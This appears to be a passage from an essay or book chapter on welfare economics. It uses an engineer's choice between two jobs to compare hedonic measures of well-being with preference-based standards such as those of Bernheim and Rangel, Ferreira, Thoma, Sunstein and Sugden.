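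Another reply is that most of the troublesome rescalings are implausible. Kaiser and Vendrik, in *How Much Can We Learn from Happiness Data?*, argue that reversing many standard results would require people to use the scale very unevenly. Some evidence suggests that they don't. Oswald (2008) asked people to mark how tall they were on a scale without numbers, and their answers rose roughly in a straight line with their measured height. Kaiser and Oswald (2022) found a roughly straight-line relationship between people's ratings of their feelings and their likelihood of later leaving a job or a partner. We can't measure happiness directly, as we can height, so neither result proves that the steps on a happiness scale are equal, but both make it hard to believe that one step is five times the size of its neighbours.

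The objection is most serious when the adviser uses other people's ratings. Maya can test her own scale directly by comparing her hours with one another. For the engineers' ratings, the adviser can check whether stretching the scale moderately changes the ranking. With Maya's figures it does, since making one step three times the size of the next put job B ahead.

### Why people mispredict their own feelings

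Maya could skip other people's ratings and imagine each job herself. In *Utility Maximization and Experienced Utility*, Kahneman and the economist Richard Thaler (2006) review evidence that people make predictable mistakes when they do this, and trace the mistakes to four sources.

People's present state affects what they expect to want later. Read and van Leeuwen (1998) asked office workers in Amsterdam to choose a snack to receive a week later. When the snack was due at a time they would probably be hungry, 78% of those who were hungry when they chose picked something unhealthy, compared with 56% of those who had just eaten. When it was due at a time they would probably be full, the figures were 42% and 26%. The workers allowed for how hungry they would be, but their current hunger still influenced them. Maya may also dread the train more if her adviser asks about it at the end of a tiring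 day, so it would be sensible to ask again on a Saturday morning.

Making a decision also draws attention to things that will hardly matter afterwards, and people exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about. This is called the focusing illusion. Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues (2006), in *Would You Be Happier If You Were Richer?*, asked working women to guess how much of the previous day people with various incomes had spent in a bad mood. They guessed 58% for those with household incomes below $20,000 and 26% for those above $100,000. The actual figures were 32% and 20%, a gap of 12 percentage points instead of 32. Maya has spent weeks weighing salary against the journey to work, but on an ordinary day in either job she would mostly be thinking about other things, such as a drawing, a colleague or her lunch.

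Faulty memories can also cause errors, as when most of the students in the cold-water experiment chose to repeat the longer pain. The same can happen with pleasure. Wirtz and colleagues (2003) had students rate their feelings during a spring holiday and again afterwards, from memory. How much they remembered enjoying the holiday predicted whether they wanted to repeat it, and their ratings at the time added nothing to the prediction.

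Finally, people underestimate hedonic adaptation, the fading of pleasure or pain as they get used to a change. Gilbert and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, asked assistant professors to predict how happy they would be if they were granted or denied tenure, a permanent post. On a seven-point scale, their predictions for the first five years averaged about 5.9 with tenure and 3.4 without it. Academics who had been granted tenure within the past five years reported an average of about 5.2, and those denied it in the same period reported about 4.7. The predicted gap was roughly five times the reported one.

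The two groups consisted of different academics, so part of the discrepancy may have other causes. Levine and colleagues (2012) also argue that some of these errors come from the questions. Someone asked to predict how she will feel after losing an election may take this to mean how she'll feel when the election is on her mind, but researchers later ask how she feels in general. Levine and colleagues found that forecasts were much more accurate when both questions clearly concerned the same thing. Wilson and Gilbert (2013) replied that the bias still appears in many studies that don't have this problem.

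The adviser should ask Maya how she would feel, hour by hour, on a typical Wednesday in her second year, rather than how she would feel about a 70-minute journey, because the answer would be closer to what the total measures.

### Asking people who have lived it

The other source of predictions is a surrogate, someone who has already lived through the option. Gilbert and colleagues (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, tested surrogates with five-minute speed dates. According to Time, 33 undergraduate women each met a male student on their own, and 25 of them predicted beforehand how much they would enjoy the date. Before predicting, each woman saw either the man's photograph and a description of him or a report of how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him. The women who saw only the report made more accurate predictions.

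In a further experiment, 88 undergraduates predicted how they would feel after a fellow student evaluated them. Those who knew only how somebody else had reacted to such an evaluation again predicted their own feelings better than those who had information about the evaluation. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* reports that using another person's reaction improved predictions by 30 to 60%. Participants in both experiments wrongly believed that information about the event would help them more.

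That belief can be reasonable in other settings, because surrogates are useful to the extent that people respond alike. The women were students at the same university, the dates lasted five minutes, and a man who was good company for one of them was probably good company for the next. A job, by contrast, lasts years, and people want very different things from one.

We can put this more exactly. Suppose that people's enjoyment of a job varies around the average for their group with a standard deviation of s. If Maya asks n randomly chosen members of the group and uses their average as her prediction, her typical error will be

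s√(1 + 1/n)

With one surrogate, the error is 1.41s. With ten it falls to 1.05s, and with a thousand it is still just over s, because adding more surrogates doesn't show how she differs from them. Asking ten engineers would therefore be nearly as informative as a large survey of the same group, as long as the ten were a fair sample.

Engineers currently in posts like job B probably aren't representative, because people choose jobs they expect to like and leave jobs they dislike. Suppose 100 engineers take such posts, and half come to rate the work at +4 and half at 0. The true average is +2. If 40 of those who rate it 0 leave within two years and everyone else stays, the average among the remaining 60 is about +3.3. An extra 0.15 on job B's work rating was enough to put Maya's jobs level, so an error of 1.3 could easily produce the wrong recommendation. The adviser can reduce this error by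 finding engineers who left, perhaps through former colleagues or a professional body.

Even a list of everyone who took such posts would include only people who wanted them. They may care more than Maya does about large projects, or mind trains less. A survey comparing their happiness with that of engineers in small practices would mix up the effect of the job with the effect of these differences.

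### What a coin toss can add

Only randomisation can fully separate the effects of a choice from the kind of person who makes it, but researchers can't order people to quit their jobs. The economist Steven Levitt randomised advice instead. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) describes a website he set up in 2013 for people struggling with a decision. Users chose a question, such as whether to quit a job or get a tattoo, and a virtual coin toss determined whether the site advised them to make the change. Levitt surveyed them two and six months later. The site produced 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job.

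After two months, 63% of respondents had followed the coin toss, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For important decisions such as quitting, moving or breaking up, the figure was 56%.

Six months later, people who had made an important change were about 1.0 point happier on a ten-point scale than those who hadn't. But the people who changed might have been different to begin with, so Levitt compared two groups formed by chance: everyone whose coin came up "change" and everyone whose coin came up "don't", whatever they went on to do. By six months, the "change" group was about 11.2 percentage points more likely to have made an important change, and about 0.24 points happier. If the coin affected happiness only by affecting what people did, the extra changes must account for the whole difference in happiness. Dividing 0.24 by 0.112 gives an estimated gain of about 2.15 points for each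 person whom the coin led to change, with a standard error of 0.65.

For quitting a job, the estimate was 5.2 points with a standard error of 2.3, so the true gain could plausibly be less than one point or more than nine. The estimate is imprecise because the coin raised the rate of quitting by only 7 percentage points, and dividing by a small number magnifies any error. The estimate for moving house was far less precise. After two months the coin had changed the proportion who moved by less than half a percentage point, and the estimated gain was 56 points on a ten-point scale, with a standard error of 451.

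The participants were also unusual. Most came through media connected with Levitt's *Freakonomics*, and they tended to be young, male, highly educated and willing to consider letting a coin decide. Only 8,159 surveys were returned at six months. Levitt used reports from friends and relatives to check whether happy people who got "change" were especially likely to reply, and found no evidence of this for important decisions. The method would still give wrong estimates if the coin's instruction affected people's happiness other than by changing their decision, for instance by making those who ignored it feel guilty.

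Levitt takes the result as evidence that people are too cautious about major changes. In standard economic theory, someone on the margin between two options should expect to be about equally well off with either. But a person with an incomplete preference hasn't judged the options to be equally good, so it is less surprising if one of them makes her much happier. This is encouraging for a hedonic adviser, since it suggests that a client's indecision doesn't mean little happiness is at stake.

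Levitt's experiment can't show which job Maya should take, because either one would be a change. He left out questions such as which of two colleges to attend, since the colleges differed from person to person. His results are relevant to whether she should leave her present job at all, but she hasn't asked about that. He also measured overall happiness at six months, which is too early to show how she would feel once either job had become routine.

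### A prediction for Maya

Maya's adviser must first choose a comparison group. A broad group, such as all commuters, provides plenty of data, but mostly about people unlike Maya. A narrow group, such as women in their thirties who design bridges and travel 70 minutes by train, may contain only three people, too few for a reliable prediction. A reasonable compromise is engineers who took a job at a firm like B's in the past five years, including those who have since left.

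The adviser then estimates how an average member of the group feels in such a job. Published research helps with parts of the day, though its findings often conflict. Stutzer and Frey (2008) found that Germans with longer commutes were less satisfied with their lives, but Dickerson, Hole and Munford (2014) followed British commuters over several years and found no such link in general. For the work itself, suppose ten engineers reconstruct a few typical days, and their ratings average 2.6 with a standard deviation of 1.2. By the formula for surrogates, this average predicts one more engineer's rating with a standard error of about 1.25.

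The adviser then adjusts the prediction for Maya herself. After shadowing a team at job B for a few days, she predicts that she would rate the work at 3.7. The adviser asks about predictions she made before earlier projects and judges that they typically missed by about 1.7 points. If the errors in the two predictions are independent, the best way to combine them is to weight each by one over its squared error, which gives about 65% of the weight to the prediction from the engineers and 35% to Maya's. The result is 3.0, the figure in her table, with a standard error of about 1.

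Working takes up eight hours of the day, so a standard error of 1 in the rating becomes one of 8 points in job B's total. If the errors follow a bell curve and everything else in the table is exactly right, the probability that job A is better is

P(A better) = Φ(1.2 / 8) = Φ(0.15) ≈ 0.56

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations above its mean. The adviser can therefore say that job A is more likely to feel better, but with a probability of only about 56%.

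Adding up more days doesn't make the adviser more certain. Over a year, job A's lead grows to about 257 points, but the standard error grows to 1,760. This is because an adviser who overestimates how much Maya would enjoy the work on Monday makes the same mistake for Tuesday. To be 90% sure that job A would make her happier, the adviser would need to predict her average rating to within about 0.12 of a point.

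The 56% figure also leaves out every other source of doubt. If the prediction for job A's work also has an independent standard error of 1, the probability falls to 54%. It could instead rise a little if the two errors tend to go in the same direction, as they would if the adviser had misjudged how much Maya enjoys engineering of any kind. Allowing for the small effect of the extra salary on her free time would cut job A's lead to about 0.3 points a day and the probability to about 52%.

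The choice could still matter a good deal to Maya's happiness, even with a probability so close to even. If she could find out exactly how she would feel about the work before deciding, she would take job B whenever it turned out better, and on these figures she would gain an average of 2.6 points a day compared with simply taking job A. That is more than twice job A's expected lead. She couldn't learn that much from any trial, but a month's secondment to job B, if the firm agreed, would probably do more for her happiness than refining the table further.

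## What preference-based standards can offer instead

Maya's adviser can tell her only that job A is slightly more likely than job B to give her happier days. Anyone who thinks welfare consists in getting what one prefers may see this as a reason to go back to her preferences and examine them more closely. Economists and philosophers have proposed several ways to do that when a person's preferences are incomplete or depend on how the question is asked.

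To compare these proposals, suppose that on several evenings the adviser asks Maya which contract she would sign if she had to decide that night. She picks job A whenever the adviser describes the journeys first, and job B whenever the adviser starts with the salaries. The terms are the same every evening, and she knows them by heart.

### Reconstructing an informed preference

One approach is to treat the conflict as the result of an error, work out what Maya would choose without the error, and recommend that. Hausman called this "preference purification". Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) describe a medical version in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. A doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose answers to an earlier survey about hypothetical treatments contradict one another. The doctor models the answers mathematically, allowing for two biases: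 a tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains and a distorted sense of probability. The doctor then removes both biases from the model and picks the treatment that the corrected model ranks highest.

Maya's adviser could try something similar. Suppose Maya gives whatever she hears first one and a half times its usual weight. Job B's extra pay is normally worth 10 points to her, and its longer journey normally subtracts 11. If she hears the salaries first, job B leads by 15 − 11 = 4 points. If she hears the journeys first, job A leads by 16.5 − 10 = 6.5 points. Without the effect of order, job A leads by 1 point, so the adviser recommends it.

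But if the pay added 11 points and the journey took away 10, Maya would give the same answers, and job B would be the better choice on the corrected figures. The adviser could narrow down the weights by varying the salaries and asking again. Even then, the adviser would be assuming that Maya gives the journey some definite weight when nobody has drawn her attention to it.

Infante and colleagues object to this assumption, arguing that purification treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts how the agent's consistent preferences are expressed. In one experiment they discuss, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others received the mug and then said at what prices they would sell it. Both groups were offered the same outcomes, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for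 the sellers. Already having a mug seems a poor reason to value it twice as highly, but nothing shows which figure is mistaken.

Infante and colleagues develop the objection with an imaginary SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but the feelings of an ordinary man called Joe. In a cafeteria, Joe takes the cream cake or the fruit, whichever is at the front. SuperReasoner knows everything about the effects of eating each, but suppose this doesn't settle which is better overall. He still feels inclined to take the one at the front. They can find no principle of sound reasoning that he would break by doing so. A perfectly rational Maya might know exactly how tired each journey would make her, and still lean towards job A whenever somebody mentioned the train first.

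This doesn't rule out every kind of purification. Infante and colleagues accept that households make a mistake when they buy the same energy on a more expensive tariff, because nearly everyone would rather pay less. Likewise, if Maya had misread a salary, her adviser could correct the mistake.

Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, takes seriously the reply that a perfectly rational person would settle on one ranking, arbitrarily if necessary, and keep to it, because inconsistent choices can be expensive. Maya, for example, ends up £500 a year poorer when she swaps jobs in a circle. But Thoma points out that this argument doesn't help with purification. An adviser couldn't find out which arbitrary ranking the perfectly rational Maya had settled on, and the real Maya's desires would be no more precise than before.

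Thoma also thinks that a hypothetical preference can be a poor guide to what a person wants now. Someone who knew everything ever published might no longer want to read or learn, but that doesn't show whether reading is in her interests today. Defenders of theories based on hypothetical preferences usually try to avoid this problem by asking what a better-informed Maya would want for the actual Maya, not for herself. A Maya who had come to love tunnels might want large projects for herself but see that the actual Maya would hate them.

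Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, defends a standard based on informed preferences, which a person can form with accurate information and careful judgement. He distinguishes these from ideal preferences, which a person would have with complete information and unlimited mental powers. He argues that the usual objections cast doubt on ideal preferences and on the preferences people happen to have, but don't undermine informed ones. Informed preferences may be partly inconsistent, and how much information a person needs may vary from choice to choice.

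This version is much easier to believe, because people can form informed preferences with ordinary abilities. But it leaves the adviser less to reconstruct. Maya already has accurate information about both jobs and has thought carefully about them for weeks, so if she had an informed preference between them, she would probably have found it by now.

Giving people information also doesn't guarantee that they will use it well. Bernheim describes a financial education experiment he ran with Sandro Ambuehl and Annamaria Lusardi. They taught people about compound interest, then asked how much they would pay for investments described in two equivalent ways. For example, $10 growing at 6% a day for 15 days comes to about $24, so someone who understands compounding should pay the same for that investment as for a promise of $24 in 15 days. The teaching improved people's knowledge and made them value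 compound investments more highly. But it didn't improve their decisions overall, because they responded to the motivational parts of the lesson, not its substance. An adviser who talks enthusiastically about job B could similarly sway Maya without helping her choose better, even if she remembered every fact afterwards.

### Counting only the choices that never reverse

Bernheim and the economist Antonio Rangel proposed a method in 2009 that doesn't require the adviser to reconstruct a hidden preference. The adviser first discards any choices that rest on a misunderstanding. Among the rest, one option ranks above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. In symbols, x ranks above y, written x P* y, under this condition:

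x P* y if and only if y ∉ C(X, f) whenever X contains both x and y

X is the set of available options. The frame, f, is the context, such as the wording or order. C(X, f) is whatever the person is willing to choose from X under that frame. Bernheim reports a proof that this is the only rule with three modest properties: it never ranks options in a circle, always follows a choice the person never reverses, and never classifies a choice that survived the first step as a mistake.

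Both jobs are available to Maya every evening, but she picks job A when she hears the journeys first and job B when she hears the salaries first. Because she sometimes picks each job over the other, neither can rank above the other, and the rule gives no ranking.

Asking Maya in more ways can't produce a ranking from these answers, because a new answer can contradict an old one but can't cancel it. Ferreira notes in *Which choices merit deference?* that the ranking tends to become less informative as choices accumulate. The rule would also be useless if there were no choices at all. Maya would trivially never have chosen either job over the other, so each would rank above the other. The theory avoids this by assuming that we know what she would choose from every set of options. Since Maya hasn't signed anything, her adviser has to rely on hypothetical choices, which Bernheim warns can be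 systematically biased.

The rule can still limit how much better one job might be. Maya's limits in the small-improvement test were salary increases of £4,000 for job A and £5,000 for job B. If these limits hold whichever order the adviser uses, job A's present advantage to her must be worth between −£4,000 and +£5,000 a year. If job A's employer offered £6,000 more a year, the adviser could recommend it without knowing where in that range its present advantage lay.

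The adviser could also get a ranking by finding that some of Maya's answers rested on a mistake. Suppose that on the evenings when she picked job B, she thought 70 minutes was the whole day's travel. If she picks job A once she understands that the trip takes 70 minutes each way, even when she hears the salaries first, the adviser should discard her earlier choices of job B and rank job A higher.

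Bernheim calls a choice a mistake only if the person misunderstood the options or their results and would have chosen differently without the misunderstanding. In his example, Norma picks a box, finds pears in it and says she would have been happier with apples. Her regret isn't enough to show a mistake, because she may simply have changed her mind. But if she says she had forgotten that the box contained pears and thought it held bananas, we have evidence of a mistake.

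Bernheim applies the same standard to a well-known finding that shoppers buy less when price tags include sales tax. The researchers assumed that people make mistakes when the tags leave the tax out. But their survey showed that shoppers knew about the tax, so Bernheim thinks the tags may instead have changed how much weight shoppers gave to different considerations. Describing Maya's journey first may also change the weight she gives it without causing any misunderstanding.

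Good advice can supply the kind of choice that the rule needs. Bernheim imagines a man, Norman, who saves nothing for retirement if left alone, but saves 10% of his income after seeing advertisements that show happy pensioners on cruise ships. He doesn't understand the consequences in either case. After an adviser explains them without recommending anything, he chooses to save 8%, and says he would choose 10% if the only alternative were saving nothing. The advertisements therefore do him good, although they teach him nothing. Maya, however, has already had a neutral explanation of her options, and her choice still depends on the order.

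### Asking which choices she would stand by

Ferreira proposes letting the person decide which of her own choices count. She confirms a choice if, at the time of the evaluation, she would want herself to make it again from the same options and under the same conditions. His example is Norah, who picks an apple when she orders a snack a week ahead but a Snickers when she chooses on the day. If we discard neither choice, Bernheim and Rangel's rule gives no ranking. Someone who trusted only deliberate choices would probably favour the apple, because people tend to choose food less impulsively a week in advance. But if Norah later says she would want herself to take the Snickers in both situations, she confirms only that choice, and the Snickers ranks higher.

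Maya's adviser could ask her at a quiet moment whether she would want to choose job B again if she heard the salaries first, and then ask the same about job A and the journeys. If she stands by choosing job A but rejects choosing job B, job A ranks higher. If she stands by both choices, they still conflict, and if she rejects both, the adviser has no choice to base a ranking on. The method helps most when someone thinks one of her choices was a mistake, but Maya may well say she could live with either.

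A person may consistently do something she wishes she didn't. In a 2019 report, just over half of British smokers said they wanted to quit. If a smoker says she disowns her smoking, Ferreira would not conclude that either smoking or quitting is better for her. But he thinks her answer gives policymakers a reason to offer free medical help with quitting, without banning cigarettes.

Ferreira and Bernheim disagree about whether a choice is still evidence of what is good for a person who later regrets it. In Ferreira's example, Norah buys standard travel insurance after careful thought and later wishes she had bought the premium kind. He no longer counts the purchase as evidence of what is good for her. Bernheim would object that relying on regret arbitrarily favours the later point of view. Ferreira has the better answer if we want to know what a person judges good for herself now, but his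 method is less helpful for deciding which of her judgements was right. The dispute hardly affects Maya yet, because she hasn't taken a job she could regret.

Whether people confirm a preference may also depend on how the adviser asks. Ferreira accepts that framing and dishonesty can distort people's reports about what they want themselves to choose. If Maya disowns job B when reminded of the train but not when reminded of the money, asking her for confirmation leaves the adviser with the same problem.

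### When there is no ranking to find

Thoma explains why an adviser might accept that there is no ranking. On her account, a person's interests depend on what she wants from the options, and she forms preferences between whole options later, when she has to choose. A cafeteria customer, for example, may want a snack that is cheap, healthy and tasty, but have to choose between three snacks that each lack a different one of these qualities. If her desires are imprecise and differ in kind, there may be no single correct way to trade them off.

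A person with unclear preferences can still be wrong about how to get what she wants. A vegetarian with a sweet tooth might pass over a mince pie because she doesn't know that it contains no meat. An adviser who told her would be serving the vegetarian's own desires. But if she knows what the snacks are and takes whichever is at eye level, her desires may not settle which one to choose, and we have no reason to think that either choice goes against her interests. Thoma uses this argument to defend Bernheim and Rangel's rule against the charge that it also relies on a hidden rational agent.

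Maya's adviser can therefore ask what she wants from a job and compare the jobs on each point. Job B does better on pay and project size, and job A does better on travel and company. If the small practice matched job B's salary and won a contract for a large bridge, job A would be at least as good on every point, and the adviser could recommend it without knowing how much each point mattered to her. At present, neither job has that advantage.

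In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Sunstein (2020) starts from the presumption that regulators should respect people's choices about their own lives, provided those choices are well enough informed and free enough from bias. Regulators may set the presumption aside if a choice would make someone's life go badly, for example by causing an early death in return for very little. In one of his examples, a car buyer turns down a $75 safety package with a rear-view camera. Before deferring to her choice, a regulator should ask whether she knew what the camera does and whether she was unrealistically optimistic about accidents.

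For an adviser, the presumption mainly applies once Maya has made a choice. Her evening answers depend on the order in which the jobs are described, so they are probably too biased to deserve much deference. If she later settles on job B for reasons she can give, the adviser should accept her choice even if job A seems likely to make her slightly happier, since neither job puts her at risk of serious harm. Until then, Sunstein's presumption lets the adviser count happiness as one consideration. But Sunstein rejects purely hedonic accounts because they leave out important things that people legitimately care about.

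The economist Robert Sugden goes further in *The Community of Advantage* (2018). As Thoma explains, his opportunity criterion ranks only sets of options, not the options themselves. A person is better off if her new set contains everything in the old one and something more. Sugden wants to justify institutions to each citizen, and thinks people can agree that having more opportunities is in their interests, whatever they want to do with them.

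Under this criterion, Maya's adviser should try to persuade both firms to keep their offers open, and perhaps ask the capital firm for a trial month. A trial that left both offers in place would give her a new option. But the criterion doesn't determine which job she should take at the end of the month. It also can't rank her present offers against a pair in which another job replaced job B, because neither set contains the other. Someone who has struggled with two options for weeks may not welcome a third, so the criterion seems more suitable for designing a labour market than for advising a person in it.

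### Whether there is an overall feeling to measure

Bernheim also objects to the hedonic standard itself, because he thinks people combine the many aspects of their experience only when a choice or a question requires it. At a given moment he may be troubled by a financial setback, happy about a success at work and irritated by a mosquito bite, yet feel no overall level of well-being. If someone asks him how he is on the whole, he has to construct an answer by weighing these feelings against one another, and the weights may depend on what the question brings to mind. He therefore regards experienced utility as a fiction, along with the idea that people already have a complete set of true preferences.

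He adds that even if every moment did have an overall feeling, nobody would feel the sum of a year's moments. Ratings from phone prompts record moments one by one but don't show how to weigh today's feelings against next year's.

A hedonist can accept that nobody feels their total happiness. Nobody feels a year's total sleep either, but a person who sleeps six hours a night still gets less sleep over the year than one who sleeps eight. We likewise calculate the total that Kahneman and colleagues propose. Someone can reject their axioms, but the fact that people don't feel the result is not a reason to do so.

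The argument about single moments is a more serious objection. Suppose that at three in the afternoon in job B, Maya is absorbed in a calculation, proud of the project and tired from the morning's train. If no fact settles how these feelings combine, a rating of 3 doesn't measure anything that existed before the adviser asked. She might say 3.5 just after being praised and 2.5 when she remembers the journey home. If her answer stood for all eight working hours, job B's daily total would be 48.3 with the higher rating and 40.3 with the lower. Job A's total is 45.5, so which job ranked higher would depend on when she was asked.

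This argument limits hedonic totals but doesn't defeat them, because not every comparison depends on the weights. If two mornings differ only because one includes an hour of toothache, the other feels better on any sensible way of combining their pleasures and pains. A hedonic adviser can treat feelings much as Bernheim treats choices, counting one option as feeling better than another only if its total is higher under every reasonable weighting. Otherwise the comparison stays open. A doctor can then still recommend a painkiller to the undecided patient in agony, but Maya's adviser can't recommend job A just because it leads by 1.2 points.

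Bernheim accepts that people construct their choices too, but he gives a reason for trusting choices more than survey answers. When Maya chooses a job, she weighs her experience to pick what would benefit her, which is also her adviser's aim, whereas in a survey she is only picking a word or number. In one of his examples, Norma says at a party that wine would make her happier than soda, but she chooses soda because she has to drive home. Her answer about happiness leaves out the drive, which matters to her.

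Bernheim also doubts that people report their happiness frankly. In pilot surveys he ran with the economist James Andreoni, few people rated their current happiness below 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, although such low ratings were common for past happiness. Patients who have had a colostomy say they are about as happy as other people, yet they are often willing to pay large sums to reverse it. Bernheim suspects that they rate their happiness relative to a new idea of what is normal. Engineers with long commutes might do the same, in which case their ratings would overstate how happy they are in job B.

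These are good reasons to prefer a steady, well-informed choice to a survey answer, but they help less with Maya, who has no steady choice. Even consistent choices may not reveal what makes a person feel best, as Bernheim (2008) shows in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*. He imagines someone who always splits a sum of money fairly because keeping it all would make him feel guilty. This person might be happier still if somebody else gave him all the money, but his choices could not reveal this, since he would be responsible for whatever he chose. Maya might likewise take job B because she would feel guilty about turning down money that could help her father, yet be relieved if the firm withdrew the offer. Bernheim's solution at the time was to define welfare in terms of choice, but a hedonist could equally conclude that we should judge welfare by something other than choice.

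Bernheim still considers happiness data useful for predicting what people would choose if they understood the consequences. If commuters misjudge how a long journey will feel, the reports of people who make such journeys may show where well-informed people would choose to live. If Maya were misjudging the train, her adviser could use the engineers' ratings this way. But if her choice of job would still depend on which facts came first, there is no single choice for the ratings to predict.

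### What people choose and what they expect to enjoy

If people nearly always chose what they expected to make them happier, preference-based and hedonic standards would rarely lead to different advice. Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Rees-Jones tested whether people do this in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012). They gave people hypothetical pairs of options, such as a job with more sleep and less pay and another with less sleep and more pay, and asked which they would choose and which they thought would give them greater well-being.

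People's answers about choice and well-being usually agreed, but the exceptions followed a pattern. The effects people expected on their sense of purpose, control over their lives, family's happiness and social status helped to explain their choices, even after the researchers allowed for expected well-being. Bad forecasting is unlikely to explain these gaps, because each person answered both questions about the same options, and a false belief about how a job would feel should have affected both answers.

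Weak self-control may account for part of the difference. Ferreira reports that the researchers also asked 929 people what they thought they would choose and what they would want themselves to choose. The answers differed in 28% of 7,302 cases. This suggests that some people who expect to take the better-paid job wish they would take the one with more sleep. Neither question was about happiness, so the figure doesn't measure how often people choose against their expected happiness.

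The same four economists later studied a real decision in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014), surveying 561 American medical students who had just ranked the hospital training posts they wanted. The students also predicted how good their lives would be in each post. These predictions implied substantially different trade-offs between features of the posts, such as prestige, than their rankings did. Expected life satisfaction came closer to their choices than expected happiness did, even when the researchers added up happiness over time.

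In another survey that Ferreira describes, Americans made trade-offs between pairs of aspects of well-being, drawn from a list of more than 100. Being a good, moral person who lives by one's values had the fourth-largest estimated weight. People evidently care about many things that an hourly record of their feelings would miss. Some of those things may not make their own lives go better, since a student might pick a prestigious hospital mainly to please her parents.

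These findings come from people who could say what they would choose, so they can't show what Maya would choose. But her adviser could usefully ask her about the four things they cover, which are purpose, control, family and status. She may have strong wishes about some of these even though she has no preference between the jobs as a whole. The table below shows what an adviser would need to know to apply each standard, and what each would currently imply for Maya.

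| Standard | Information needed | Verdict on Maya's jobs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonic total | Predicted feelings for each hour and a way to combine them | Job A, with a probability of roughly 52 to 56% | Leaves out goods other than feeling; small leads depend on uncertain ratings |
| Informed preference (Fumagalli) | What she would prefer with accurate facts and careful thought | None so far | The adviser may invent a preference that she doesn't have |
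| Choices that never reverse (Bernheim and Rangel) | Her choices under different descriptions, and evidence of any misunderstanding | None at the current salaries | No ranking wherever her choices conflict |
| Confirmed choices (Ferreira) | Her choices, and which of them she would want to repeat | Whichever job she stands by choosing, if she disowns choosing the other | Her second thoughts may also depend on the question |
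| Desires about features (Thoma) | What she wants from a job and how well each job provides it | None, because each job is better in some ways | Imprecise desires leave many trade-offs open |
| Rebuttable presumption (Sunstein) | Whether her choice is informed and unbiased, and whether it risks serious harm | Whichever job she settles on for good reasons | Little guidance before she has chosen |
| Opportunity (Sugden) | Which options are open to her | Keep both offers open and add a trial if possible | No help in choosing between the options |

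## When to recommend on hedonic grounds, and how

Maya's adviser predicts that she would enjoy job A slightly more, and most of the rival standards don't rank the jobs. That is a weak basis for recommending a job, but other cases offer a much stronger one. Suppose a student with no preference must choose between two rooms in the same building at the same rent, one of which overlooks a busy road. In *QALYs versus Experience*, a lecture on how health economists value illness, Kahneman (2008) lists loud background noise with chronic pain and depression among the conditions that people don't get used to very well, because they can't stop attending to them. The student's adviser can simply recommend the quiet room.

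### Four conditions for a recommendation

The student's choice meets four conditions, which an adviser could check before recommending any option because of how it will feel:

1. The options differ mainly in how they feel to live through.
2. Similar people who have lived through them provide good evidence.
3. The predicted gap in feeling is clearly larger than its uncertainty.
4. The person has no firm aim, apart from enjoyment, that the choice affects.

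If the options also differ in other ways, an adviser who compares only feelings is assuming that those differences don't matter. *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) describes a study in which dialysis patients and healthy people were prompted at random moments for a week to record their moods. The two groups' moods differed only slightly, so an adviser who looked at mood alone would conclude that kidney failure is almost harmless.

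Evidence from people who are only imagining an option can be badly wrong. Kahneman and David Schkade found that Americans, wherever they lived, believed Californians were happier than other people, but Californians were no happier. This is the focusing illusion again, since the question makes people think of the climate, which residents rarely think about. An adviser who relied on this common belief would recommend moving to California without good reason.

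When the gap is much smaller than its standard error, a recommendation is little better than a coin toss, even though it may sound like expert advice. If the errors follow a bell curve, a gap as large as its standard error gives the adviser about an 84% chance of picking the more enjoyable option, and a gap twice as large gives about 98%. Job A's lead is only 0.15 of its standard error. How sure the adviser needs to be also depends on how easily the person can reverse the choice, so the adviser needs less certainty to recommend a room for one term than an operation.

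Maya can usually find out more before she decides, and a firm recommendation might tempt her to stop looking. But if both employers demanded an answer tonight, the adviser could fairly give her the argument a hedonist might make, that even a 56% chance favours job A and that she loses nothing by following it if she has no preference.

Finally, the person may have an aim that matters more to her than enjoyment. Loewenstein and Ubel mention people who endure long periods of stress to care for a sick relative. A record of a daughter's feelings might suggest that she would be happier with her mother in a nursing home, and she might want to know that. But an adviser who recommended the home for that reason alone would be telling her to give up something she had already decided to do.

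### Loewenstein and Ubel's case for using both utilities

Loewenstein and Ubel argue that neither decision utility nor experienced utility is an adequate measure of welfare on its own. If we infer welfare from choices, we can never conclude that a person chose badly, yet people's choices sometimes conflict with their stated preferences. In one study they describe, people chose between two operations for colon cancer. Each cured 80% of patients without complications. After the first operation, the other 20% died. After the second, 16% died and 4% survived with a complication, such as a wound infection lasting a year. More than 90% of participants preferred each complication to death, but most chose the first operation.

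Experienced utility has the opposite weakness, because it misses things that people care about but that hardly affect their moods. Loewenstein and Ubel's main example is the colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag. They asked colostomy patients to imagine having ten years to live. The median patient would give up 18 months to spend the remaining time with a normal bowel, although the patients' moods were similar to other people's.

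Patients like these don't seem to exaggerate their happiness when they know that a survey is about their illness. Researchers telephoned people with Parkinson's disease and told half of them that the call came from their clinic. The others heard only that local university researchers were calling. Both groups reported the same life satisfaction. In another study, people with diabetes or emphysema rated 26 other circumstances, including dandruff and an unpleasant boss, much as healthy people did, but rated their own illness as less bad than healthy people did. This suggests that they weren't just using the scale differently.

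A hedonist could better reply that asking patients about giving up months of life makes them concentrate on the colostomy, so their answers may exaggerate how much they would gain by losing it. Dolan (2011), in *Using Happiness to Value Health*, makes this point about someone who walks with a cane. When asked what walking normally would be worth, she imagines actively enjoying it, but she would soon take it for granted.

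Loewenstein and Ubel have some evidence against this reply. They developed an exercise in which people recalled how their feelings about past events had faded. Afterwards, people rated the quality of life with paraplegia or an amputated leg higher. But the exercise had no significant effect on how much life they would give up, or what risk of death they would accept, to avoid a disability.

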